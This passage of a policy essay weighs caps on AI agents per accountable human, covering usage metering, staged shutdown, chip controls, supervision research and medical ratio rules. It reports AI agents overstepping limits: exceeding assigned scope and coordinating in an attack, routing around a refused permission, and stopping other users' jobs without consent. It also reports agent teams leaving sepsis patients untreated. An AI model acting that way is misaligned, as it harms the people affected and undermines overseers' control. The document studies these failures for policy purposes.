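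Monthly reports to a regulator would reveal less. Each provider would send a total for each accountable human, and the regulator would add up the totals and fine anyone over the limit. The regulator would still learn how much each named person used at each provider, but not at what hour. But someone could run 300 agents on the first of the month, and the regulator would find out only weeks later. A fine can deter an established company, but it does little against someone who has already closed the account.

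To count use while preserving privacy, a regulator could issue each person 50 digital vouchers a day, each worth 100,000 tokens on some standard model. It would use a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that would let it sign each voucher without seeing the serial number, much like signing a paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The provider would check the signature and add the serial number to a shared list, so that nobody could spend the voucher twice. The regulator would know that a person had collected the vouchers but not where they were spent, and a provider would learn nothing about that person's use elsewhere.

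The vouchers, like cash, would be as easy to sell as tradable allowances, and the list of spent vouchers wouldn't show the sales. A provider could require proof that a voucher belongs to the person who accepted the agent, but that person could still lend out their credential. Exa's anonymous counter for World ID holders doesn't use vouchers, but it lets the service link all of one person's requests.

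For companies, the register is the best of the three options. It would list supervisors whose names the law requires anyway, and blocking excess use in advance matters more than keeping a company's agent use confidential. For private users, a register would record the habits of millions of people who answer only for their own assistants. Vouchers would protect their privacy better, if the government considered it necessary to cap their use at all.

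### When the allowance runs out

At present, the provider rejects the next request once a customer reaches its limit. If an organisation reaches its tier's spending cap, Anthropic pauses its access until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation obtains a higher limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that resending the request does not restore access until the customer deals with the limit.

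Such a rejection is harmless for a chatbot, but an agent makes a separate request for each step, and the rejection can fall between any two of them. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database could be stopped with half of them moved. It could not work out how to undo the move, because that would take another request. If a second model monitoring the agents drew on the same allowance, the rejection could stop it too, leaving agents at another provider running unmonitored.

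Resending the request can also cause harm. OpenAI advises developers not to resend a request automatically if an error arrives after they have begun using the streamed answer. For example, the agent may already have sent a payment based on the first half of the answer.

A legal cap should therefore stop work in stages. When only a set share of the allowance remains, the provider or the firm's software would warn the accountable human and refuse to start new sub-agents. Agents already running would finish or reverse their current action, save their progress and stop. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a vendor's guide, similarly advises stopping the task, saving its state and notifying a named owner, but it reports no test of how reliably agents do this.

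If n agents are running and each needs c tokens to stop safely, the reserve must be at least n × c. Ten agents that need 20,000 tokens each would require 200,000, which is 4 per cent of a 5-million-token allowance. The reserve needs a fixed size, because otherwise firms would describe ordinary work as winding down. For work that cannot safely stop, such as monitoring patients, the law could let the firm borrow from the next day's allowance if a human takes over the decisions in the meantime. The law could not let the firm grant itself more, as companies can with their internal limits. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide*, administrators can work through a queue of members' requests for higher spending limits.

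The moment of the reset matters as well. If allowances renew at midnight, someone can use 5 million tokens just before it and another 5 million just after. Anthropic's rate limits avoid such jumps with a token bucket, an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. If the bucket holds B tokens and refills at r tokens an hour, the most anyone can use in t hours is

B + r × t.

If a person's allowance held at most 500,000 tokens and refilled steadily at 5 million a day, they could use up to about 917,000 tokens in any two hours. With a daily quota of 5 million that reset at midnight, they could use 10 million in the two hours around the reset.

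### Open-weight models on rented and owned chips

When someone runs an open-weight model on rented chips, the cloud company is the only outsider with a record of that use. It knows who pays, which chips they rent and for how long. It does not normally see tokens and does not see agents, so chip-hours are the natural unit for measuring use.

Chip-hours give only an upper bound on the work done. One H100 running at full speed for 24 hours performs about 85 times the daily allowance of 10¹⁸ FLOP described earlier, but a customer whose chip sits idle half the time uses half as much. In theory, the same chip could generate 50,000 tokens per second with a model of 10¹⁰ active parameters, enough for 1,000 agents at 50 tokens per second each. Delays in fetching data from memory make the real rate much lower, but even a tenth of the theoretical rate would support 100 agents on one rented chip.

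The customer can keep better records than the cloud provider. NVIDIA's Dynamo software accepts an identifier for each agent's chain of work and another for its parent, which would be enough to reconstruct which agent started which. But NVIDIA notes that Dynamo records these identifiers in its traces only if the operator turns tracing on, so an inspector would be relying on a log that the inspected firm can disable.

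When users own their hardware, there is not even a rental bill. A large company with its own data centre is still visible from its chip purchases, its electricity use and the building itself, but a student running a small model on a laptop leaves no such trace.

### Checks on cloud customers and chip buyers

American cloud companies do not yet appear to have a general legal duty to verify who their AI customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they check the identity of foreign customers, but AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that Gottheimer and the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI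 Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, is renewing his call for the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

The checks that are in force come from export controls. Since January 2026, companies that want to sell the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China or Macau can get a case-by-case review instead of a presumed refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions, which include these:

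- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must check its own customers' identities and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.
- The exporter must list remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

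The first condition is a ratio rule, like a cap per human. Chip exports may not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers. Officials can check both numbers against shipping records, which is much easier than checking the number of agents. But the ratio restricts sales, not use, so a chip that one person runs all day counts the same as a chip that a thousand people share.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began regulating rented access to advanced chips. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect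 ownership from China and other listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule took effect on 19 November and applies to overseas data centres that supply "significant" compute to such companies.

A cap would also require tracing indirect owners, to add up the use of companies under common control. But the export rules require only enough tracing to establish which country a customer belongs to, so a data centre can comply fully without knowing which person is accountable for the work on its chips.

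### Plan A and the dispute over surveillance

Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would track the chips themselves. The AI forecasting group wants the United States and China to agree on limits to AI development that each can verify without trusting the other. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, describes how it would work. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their operations and prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that either government could use to halt them.

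Critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines similarly. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most people who do not make or sell the drugs never notice. The essay guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden and add a few per cent to the price of chips. It also argues that several such controls already exist, citing the January export conditions. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the conditions apply only to exporters seeking licences for China and Macau, whereas Plan A would cover the whole industry.

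The comparison with medicines fits Plan A well but fits a cap per person badly. In the American system, pharmacies also enter each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Plan A needs no such database, because an inspector checking a treaty only has to know where the chips are and what the data centre does with them. A cap that covered private users would need one to track each person's total. The objection about surveillance is stronger against the cap than against Plan A, though it would be much weaker if the cap applied only to companies.

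Astral Codex Ten points out that people already tolerate closer monitoring. Banks see every purchase a customer makes by card, and OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user's violent conversations to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada. A usage meter would be less intrusive than either in one respect, since it needs only totals, not the content of conversations. But the government would still learn something new if it could link a total to a named person.

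Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but would not search for existing ones. It would also leave phones and laptops alone, because training one leading model on them would require linking an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. These gaps matter more for a cap than for Plan A's own purpose, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. An ordinary computer can already run a small agent, and people could keep using models released before the ban for as long as they kept the files.

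### Whom each layer can reach

| Layer | Users it reaches | What it can measure | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Customers of the models it runs | Tokens by account, model and minute | Anyone running an open-weight model elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Anyone who rents its chips | Chip-hours by customer | Owners of chips, and people who use a customer's service without an account at the cloud |
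| Registered data centre | Companies with large stocks of their own chips | Chips, electricity and, with suitable hardware, operations | Small sites below the registration threshold |
| Chip maker or seller | First buyers, and later ones if resale needs permission | Chips sold | Owners of ordinary computers and of chips sold before registration began |

Model providers are the best place to start, because they can measure actual use and refuse a request within seconds. Cloud companies would have to enforce the limits at the same time, or a firm that reached its limit could move its agents to an open-weight model on rented chips within hours. Large companies with their own data centres could avoid both kinds of check, but they are few and conspicuous enough for inspectors to visit.

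A government could exempt small owners, say anyone with fewer than ten AI chips, which would spare hobbyists and university laboratories. But if one chip can run 100 small agents, someone with nine chips could run 900 without answering to anyone. A lower threshold would catch more of these owners but require more inspections of private premises, and no threshold for AI chips would cover agents that run on ordinary computers.

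## How many agents one person can oversee

A regulator that can count agents and meter their use still has to choose k. Davenport's figure of ten is his own judgement, and lawmakers set the ratios for doctors and pilots for other kinds of work. Justifying a number for AI agents would require evidence of how supervision changes as one person takes on more of them. The oldest research on this question is about robots.

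### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it in 2003 as a way to measure how much of a user's attention a robot takes up. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work usefully while nobody attends to it. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person then needs to get it going again. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to NT / IT others, so

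fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If an AI agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can keep 27 / 3 + 1 = 10 agents busy.

This works only if no two agents need her at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, who studied drones, therefore added the time that a machine spends waiting, WT. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another one, because she needs a moment to work out what it has been doing, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. The formula becomes

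fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Three minutes of waiting reduce the number of agents in the example from 10 to 5.5 (27 / 6 + 1). Waiting time also grows with the number of agents, because the queue gets longer. A regulator would therefore have to measure it with nearly as many agents as the proposed limit allows, since there would be hardly any waiting in a trial with two or three.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

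| Minutes working alone | Minutes of attention | Minutes waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 27 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 270 | 3 | 0 | 91 |
| 270 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 | 28 |

If an agent works alone ten times as long and the person still spends three minutes on it, fan-out rises to 91. But the agent also produces about ten times as much for her to check, and if checking takes ten times as long, fan-out falls back to 10. Better agents justify a higher k only if checking takes less time relative to the time agents spend on the work.

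In the last row, a supervisor who glances at each result for a minute has a fan-out of 28, almost three times that of a colleague who reads carefully. Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep busy, so carelessness raises it. A regulator could use it only after deciding how thorough the supervision has to be. Also, a software agent that has paused for an answer usually does no damage, unlike a drone, which may crash if it waits too long.

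Even for robots, fan-out can underestimate how many one person can manage. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest manageable team always equalled or exceeded the fan-out estimate. The maximum depended on how much neglect and interaction times varied and on the order in which the person attended to the robots. When the person attended to them first come, first served, the team surveyed much less of an area than it did under a better schedule.

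The time a supervisor spends interacting with an agent would be hard to measure directly, because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long robots were active and how many a person could operate, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort. A firm could do the same from its agents' logs. The results would differ greatly between products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed practitioners in 2025 about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use, found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step takes 30 seconds and the person needs a minute to intervene, ten steps give a fan-out of 6. An agent that works unattended all day would have a far higher fan-out, and a single k would have to cover both.

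### One commander and a hundred robots

People can direct far more machines than these figures suggest if the machines work in groups. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues studied this in field exercises for DARPA, the US military's research agency. At an army training site built to resemble a town, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 small drones and ground robots through a virtual reality display. The commander chose a task, such as watching a building, and the software selected the vehicles and planned their routes. An algorithm continuously estimated the commander's workload from physical signs recorded by body-worn sensors.

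The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. One person can therefore direct a hundred machines, at least with training and for the length of an exercise.

This supports a k of 100 only for some kinds of work. The commander's workload came largely from giving orders and dealing with problems, so it depended less on the number of vehicles than on the number of separate tasks. A hundred drones watching five buildings may need about as much attention as five agents, but the work of a hundred coding agents repairing unrelated programs cannot be grouped into a few tasks. Mistakes are also harder to spot in code, where a wrong line looks much like a right one, than on a map, where a drone on the wrong street is visible at once. And completing a mission does not prove that the commander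 would have noticed a single vehicle doing something forbidden, which an accountable human would have to answer for.

### Anthropic's own workforce

Language-model agents already outnumber the people directing them at some companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, found that by August 2026 interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This figure excludes agents that run fully autonomously, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

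Suppose a law allowed ten agent-hours for each hour worked by anyone on the payroll. With only interactive agents counted, Anthropic as a whole would comply, but its research organisation would be at almost twice the limit. If only named supervisors' hours counted, the whole company could easily exceed the limit too.

The ratios show what one company does, not that its supervision works. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, and for non-technical staff it came to half the working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department, which assume 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

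| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer would need ten or eleven colleagues doing nothing but reading the agents' output. Under the same assumptions, an agent writing 50 tokens per second without pause produces text nine times as fast as a person can read it, so a rule that the accountable human must read everything would require nine people per agent. That standard therefore cannot justify a cap that allows one or more agents per person. Much of what agents write is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but then the supervisor has to choose what to look at, and choosing well matters more than the number of agents.

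The agents make it harder to choose which case to attend to first. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein considers this a coordination failure, because the agents have too little information about what the engineer is doing to time their interruptions well. As with the robots, the number of agents one person can manage depends on whether she can attend to the urgent cases first.

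Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was also spent waiting for a person. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that this figure includes time when employees have gone home for the night. The share during working hours must therefore be lower. If it is still high, a cap near the present ratio would reduce the company's output less than it appears to, because an eleventh agent would often just wait for a person too.

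Employees have responded by automating part of the supervision. The share of interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10 to 22 per cent. A regulator would have to decide whether someone who reads a monitoring agent's reports is still overseeing the agents it monitors.

The Korean summary reports that people deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by humans. This counts against a low cap, because if overseeing too many agents let many more faults through, agents' code should have been deleted or reversed more often. The comparison is limited because engineers chose when to adopt agents, people only reverse faults they find, and the data come from a company whose employees know the technology unusually well.

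### When approval becomes a habit

Many agents ask for permission before acting, but people who see many such requests begin to approve them without reading, a pattern known as approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" option just to make the prompts go away. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

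*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the collection includes only incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

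Users who switch off the prompts may be avoiding hundreds of them in a session. Suppose an agent sends 200 prompts in a day and each deserves 30 seconds of thought. One agent would take up 100 minutes of its supervisor's day, and ten would take almost 17 hours. A supervisor who did nothing else for eight hours could oversee four. A legislator could derive k from a standard of care in this way, although a developer could raise the result by making agents send fewer prompts.

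People who check an agent's work carefully may still miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. An inspector therefore can't rely on approval logs, signs of activity or a supervisor's belief that she is coping to judge whether oversight is working. Lowering k would give the supervisor more time for each agent, but she would still need to know which test to run.

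Reviewing finished work does not fully replace approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing AI systems' output does not reliably catch their patterns of error, and that developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. They conclude that people have to supervise agents while the agents run. This strengthens the case for protecting the supervisor's attention. But a limit on decisions per hour would do that more directly than a limit on agents, because one agent that asks 200 questions a day is more tiring to supervise than ten that ask five each.

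Neely proposes sending fewer requests, keeping a short list of actions that always need a person, and having a different system run a second check. Regulators could also test a supervisor's attention by slipping in requests she ought to refuse, then raising the number of agents until she approved too many of those requests. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. Testing supervisors this way would give a k for a given kind of work, with a known error rate, and regulators could repeat the test as agents changed.

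### Whether numbers themselves cause harm

The case for limiting agents would be stronger if groups of agents behaved worse than single ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders could not talk to one another.

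In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

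Teams let more sepsis patients go untreated than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm that tests a single agent therefore can't predict from that test how a team of the same agents will behave.

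Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They used another model to check the transcripts for three behaviours: testing the complete program, finding that it harmed patients, and trying to fix it. Teams tested less often than single agents, found fewer harms, and were less likely to try to fix the harms they found. Averaged across the models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 percentage points to 4 once the analysis controlled for these behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

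Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change anyone's part. On the sepsis task, this brought teams' results back to the single agent's range.

The team of nine would fit under a cap of ten agents per human. If diffusion of responsibility begins with so few agents, only a cap close to one could prevent it, and a firm under that cap would lose most of the benefit of using teams. Appointing a safety lead would burden the firm much less. The experiment also didn't compare teams of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether ninety agents would be worse than nine. All the models came from one developer, and the tasks had no solution that met both goals.

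Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. They ran up to five models, including Claude, GPT and Qwen models, through 77 scenarios in which users competed for a shared resource. In one arrangement, each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. In the other, one shared agent served everybody. With Claude Opus 5, the results in three of the four settings were these:

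| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent per user | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding four people's changes to a program before a deadline | Value of the changes added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar, with 17 to 52 callers | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

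In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and bookings, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Team size mattered most when agents competed for computing power. The share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16 with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so their size may not account for the whole drop. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Those runs usually had better results overall, though perhaps not for the users whose jobs were affected.

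A cap per accountable human would not prevent any of this. Even the strictest cap would allow sixteen researchers to have one agent each. A single agent for all sixteen would work better, but it would make it less clear who is accountable, because the agent would have to act against the wishes of some of the people it served. These were also coordination failures, and most wasted resources without putting anyone in danger.

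Better organisation helped too. In the computing task, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and make the booking before ending the call. With the same number of agents, the success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, which was higher than the shared agent's. Both studies support rules about who takes charge within a team more than they support a limit on its size.

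### Limits on what agents may do

Some people would regulate what agents can do instead of how many a person can run. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that the law should require stricter safeguards for agents with more authority. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules, while one that can log in to working systems, run code or spend money would need stricter controls, such as limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to shut it down. He considers authority easier to observe than intelligence, because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database.

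Authority is also easier to observe than the number of agents. An inspector can check a list of permissions without deciding whether a tree of sub-agents counts as one agent or thirty. Limits on authority work against harms that a cap on the number of agents cannot prevent, because even one agent is dangerous if it controls a power station.

Restricting agents' authority can increase the number one person can oversee. A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can act freely because it cannot reach anything outside. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In the earlier example, each agent's 200 daily requests would fall to 32, so one person spending 30 seconds on each request could oversee 30 agents instead of four. However, the remaining prompts may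 be the harder ones, and how well a sandbox protects depends on how it is configured.

Permissions apply to single acts, but a series of permitted acts can produce a forbidden result, as the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests. Suppose one agent may read customer records and write a summary, and another may publish summaries on the firm's website. Together they can publish customers' details, and whoever approves the last step may see only a routine upload. A cap on agents per person would leave fewer combinations to check, but this one needs only two agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a related problem, in which an agent that has been refused one permission finds another route to the same end and exceeds its task without crossing any boundary.

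Both kinds of failure can occur in one incident. METR's August 2026 account of the Hugging Face attack, which Tsipursky cites, describes hundreds of agents that went beyond their assigned scope and coordinated with one another.

The best reply to Tsipursky is that some acts are harmless once but harmful in bulk. Suppose an agent is allowed to file requests for public records with a town hall. One request is a citizen's right, but 10,000 in a morning would overwhelm the office, even if every agent stayed within its authority. Tsipursky's list of safeguards includes rate limits, but a limit of one request a day per agent would still let someone with 10,000 agents send 10,000 requests. To prevent this, the town hall would have to add up the requests from every agent that answers to the same person, which amounts to a cap on requests per accountable human.

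## Existing limits on how much one person may supervise

Research on attention has not produced a k that a legislator could copy into a statute. Regulators in medicine and transport have had to set such numbers anyway. Five of their rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Limit per person | Counted unit | Records | Penalty | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicare, anaesthesiologists | 4 | Operations directed at once | Start and stop times, the doctor's notes | Lower pay, damages for false claims | Notes written in advance |
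| Texas, doctors who delegate prescribing | 7 | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, as full-time equivalents | Written agreements, notes of meetings | Discipline by the medical board | Doctors who sign for a fee |
| Florida, pharmacists | 3 to 6 when dispensing | Technicians | Staff lists | Discipline by the pharmacy board | No limit on prescriptions |
| United States, small drones | 1 | Aircraft in flight | Pilot certificates, aircraft registration | Fines, loss of the certificate | Outsiders can't see who controls which drone |
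| China, driverless taxis | 3 | Vehicles per remote safety officer | The operator's staffing records | Loss of local permission to operate | Firms could give the job another name |

### Four operations at once

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays an anaesthesiologist to direct up to four operations at the same time. A nurse anaesthetist, an assistant or a doctor in training stays with each patient. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows no change to this rule, 42 CFR 415.110, since 1998. For every patient, the anaesthesiologist must:

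1. examine the patient beforehand;
2. prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
3. personally take part in the most demanding stages, including induction (putting the patient to sleep) and emergence (waking the patient) where they apply;
4. make sure that a qualified person does the rest;
5. check on the patient at frequent intervals;
6. stay physically present and available for emergencies;
7. provide the care the patient needs afterwards.

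These duties can limit the doctor to fewer than four operations at once. Suppose each operation lasts two hours, and induction and emergence each take 15 minutes of her time. Four simultaneous operations would take up the full two hours, leaving her no time to examine anyone or deal with an emergency. She can direct four only if they last longer or the demanding stages are shorter.

The limit is a condition of payment, so a doctor who directs a fifth operation at the same time earns less. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rates in *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017). It measures the fee in units, with a base number for the procedure and one more for every 15 minutes. A doctor who directs an operation receives half of what she would earn by doing it alone. If she directs four two-hour operations with seven base units each, she earns half of 15 units for each, or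 30 in total. If she adds a fifth, Medicare allows only three base units per operation, plus one if she can document that she was present at induction. She would then earn between 15 and 20 units for all five, a cut of at least a third. According to AAPC, which trains and certifies medical billing staff, the lower rate applies even if the fifth operation overlaps with the others for only a minute.

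This design removes the financial reason to exceed the limit without requiring anyone to prove harm. However, a group of anaesthetists can avoid the test by billing for a nurse anaesthetist who works without medical direction. Medicare then pays the nurse the full fee instead of splitting it equally between the doctor and the nurse, so a group that employs both receives the same total. The ratio therefore limits what doctors may claim for supervision more than it limits how many cases a hospital has each doctor cover.

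The rule counts simultaneous operations, which resemble agents running at once. An auditor can find the highest number by putting the start and stop times of all the doctor's operations in order, then adding one at each start and subtracting one at each stop. The agency counts every patient, including those Medicare does not insure. Otherwise, a doctor who directed one Medicare patient and five others would appear to have a single case. The doctor's bill includes a code for the type of supervision but does not list her other patients, so Medicare relies on her honesty until someone examines the hospital's records.

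### Records of supervision that did not happen

Start and stop times prove that operations overlapped but not that the doctor came into the room, so the rule requires her to document her own part in the patient's record. At the University of California's medical centre in Irvine, a professor of anaesthesiology, Dennis O'Connor, alleged in a 2008 lawsuit that colleagues filled in these reports before procedures started and that some of those colleagues had been in a different building. The university denied the allegations but agreed to pay $1.2 million, of which O'Connor received $120,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC to pay $1.2 million to settle suit targeting UCI Medical Center* (2013). California's medical board had already reprimanded the department's former head for stating, before the anaesthesia had begun, that a patient was "stable" and "comfortable" throughout a procedure.

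Investigators who visited the hospital in May 2008 also found inadequate staffing and substandard equipment checks, and, besides facing a settlement, the hospital risked losing its eligibility for Medicare, according to California Healthline's *Medicare Funds in Limbo at UC-Irvine Medical Center After Report*.

The department bought a computer system that records vital signs directly and time-stamps each entry. Its associate chair told the student newspaper, New University, that filling in records early was now "almost impossible" (*New Computers Prevent False Reports*, 2008). The system cost about $1.5 million, and fewer than 5 per cent of American hospitals had one. AI agents already run on computers that can time-stamp every action at almost no cost, so this fraud would be easier to prevent. But a time stamp only stops a doctor from writing at eight o'clock that she was present at ten.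 She can still write it at ten from her office, just as a supervisor can approve an agent's work at the right moment without reading it.

Vague duties also weaken enforcement. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue over a fraudulent bill on the government's behalf. The government can recover up to three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, and the person who sued receives a share. In the Eighth Circuit case *United States ex rel. Donegan v. Anesthesia Assocs. of Kan. City, PC*, Timothy Donegan alleged that his former employer, an anaesthesia group in Kansas City, charged for medical direction although its anaesthesiologists were not in the operating room when patients emerged from anaesthesia. The group interpreted emergence as continuing in the recovery room, where its doctors did see patients.

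The court ruled for the group in 2016. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) explains that a defendant with a reasonable reading of an ambiguous regulation could not be liable under the Act, and it advised clients to record their interpretations as they made them. The Supreme Court made this defence much harder to use in 2023, when it held in *Schutte v. SuperValu* that liability depends on what the defendant actually believed. A reasonable reading that lawyers find afterwards does not help. Even so, the 2016 case about whether doctors were present depended on the meaning of one word, and a law that required people to "review" their agents' work would be open to the same kind of dispute.

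Enforcement also covers surgeons who are absent from their own operations. In 2023, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, its physician group and the surgeon James Luketich agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a government case. The government alleged that Luketich performed up to three operations at once, was not always present for the critical parts and left some patients under anaesthesia for hours, according to Report on Medicare Compliance's *UPMC Settles FCA Case on Overlapping Surgeries* (2023). The settlement also required an external audit. Two other companies reported themselves and paid $254,203.55 because they had allegedly billed for timed anaesthesia services when no provider was present, according to HHS OIG's *National Providers in Healthcare and Medstream Anesthesia Hawaii Agreed to Pay $254,000* (2026).

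### How coverage affects patients

In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) tested whether patients do worse when their anaesthesiologist covers more operations at once. They used records of major inpatient surgery, excluding heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They calculated the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering from sign-in and sign-out times. If a doctor covered two operations for the first hour of a two-hour operation and four for the second, the average was three. They matched patients with similar health, operations and hospitals, which left 578,815 patients, and counted deaths within 30 days and six kinds of major complication.

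| Average number of operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

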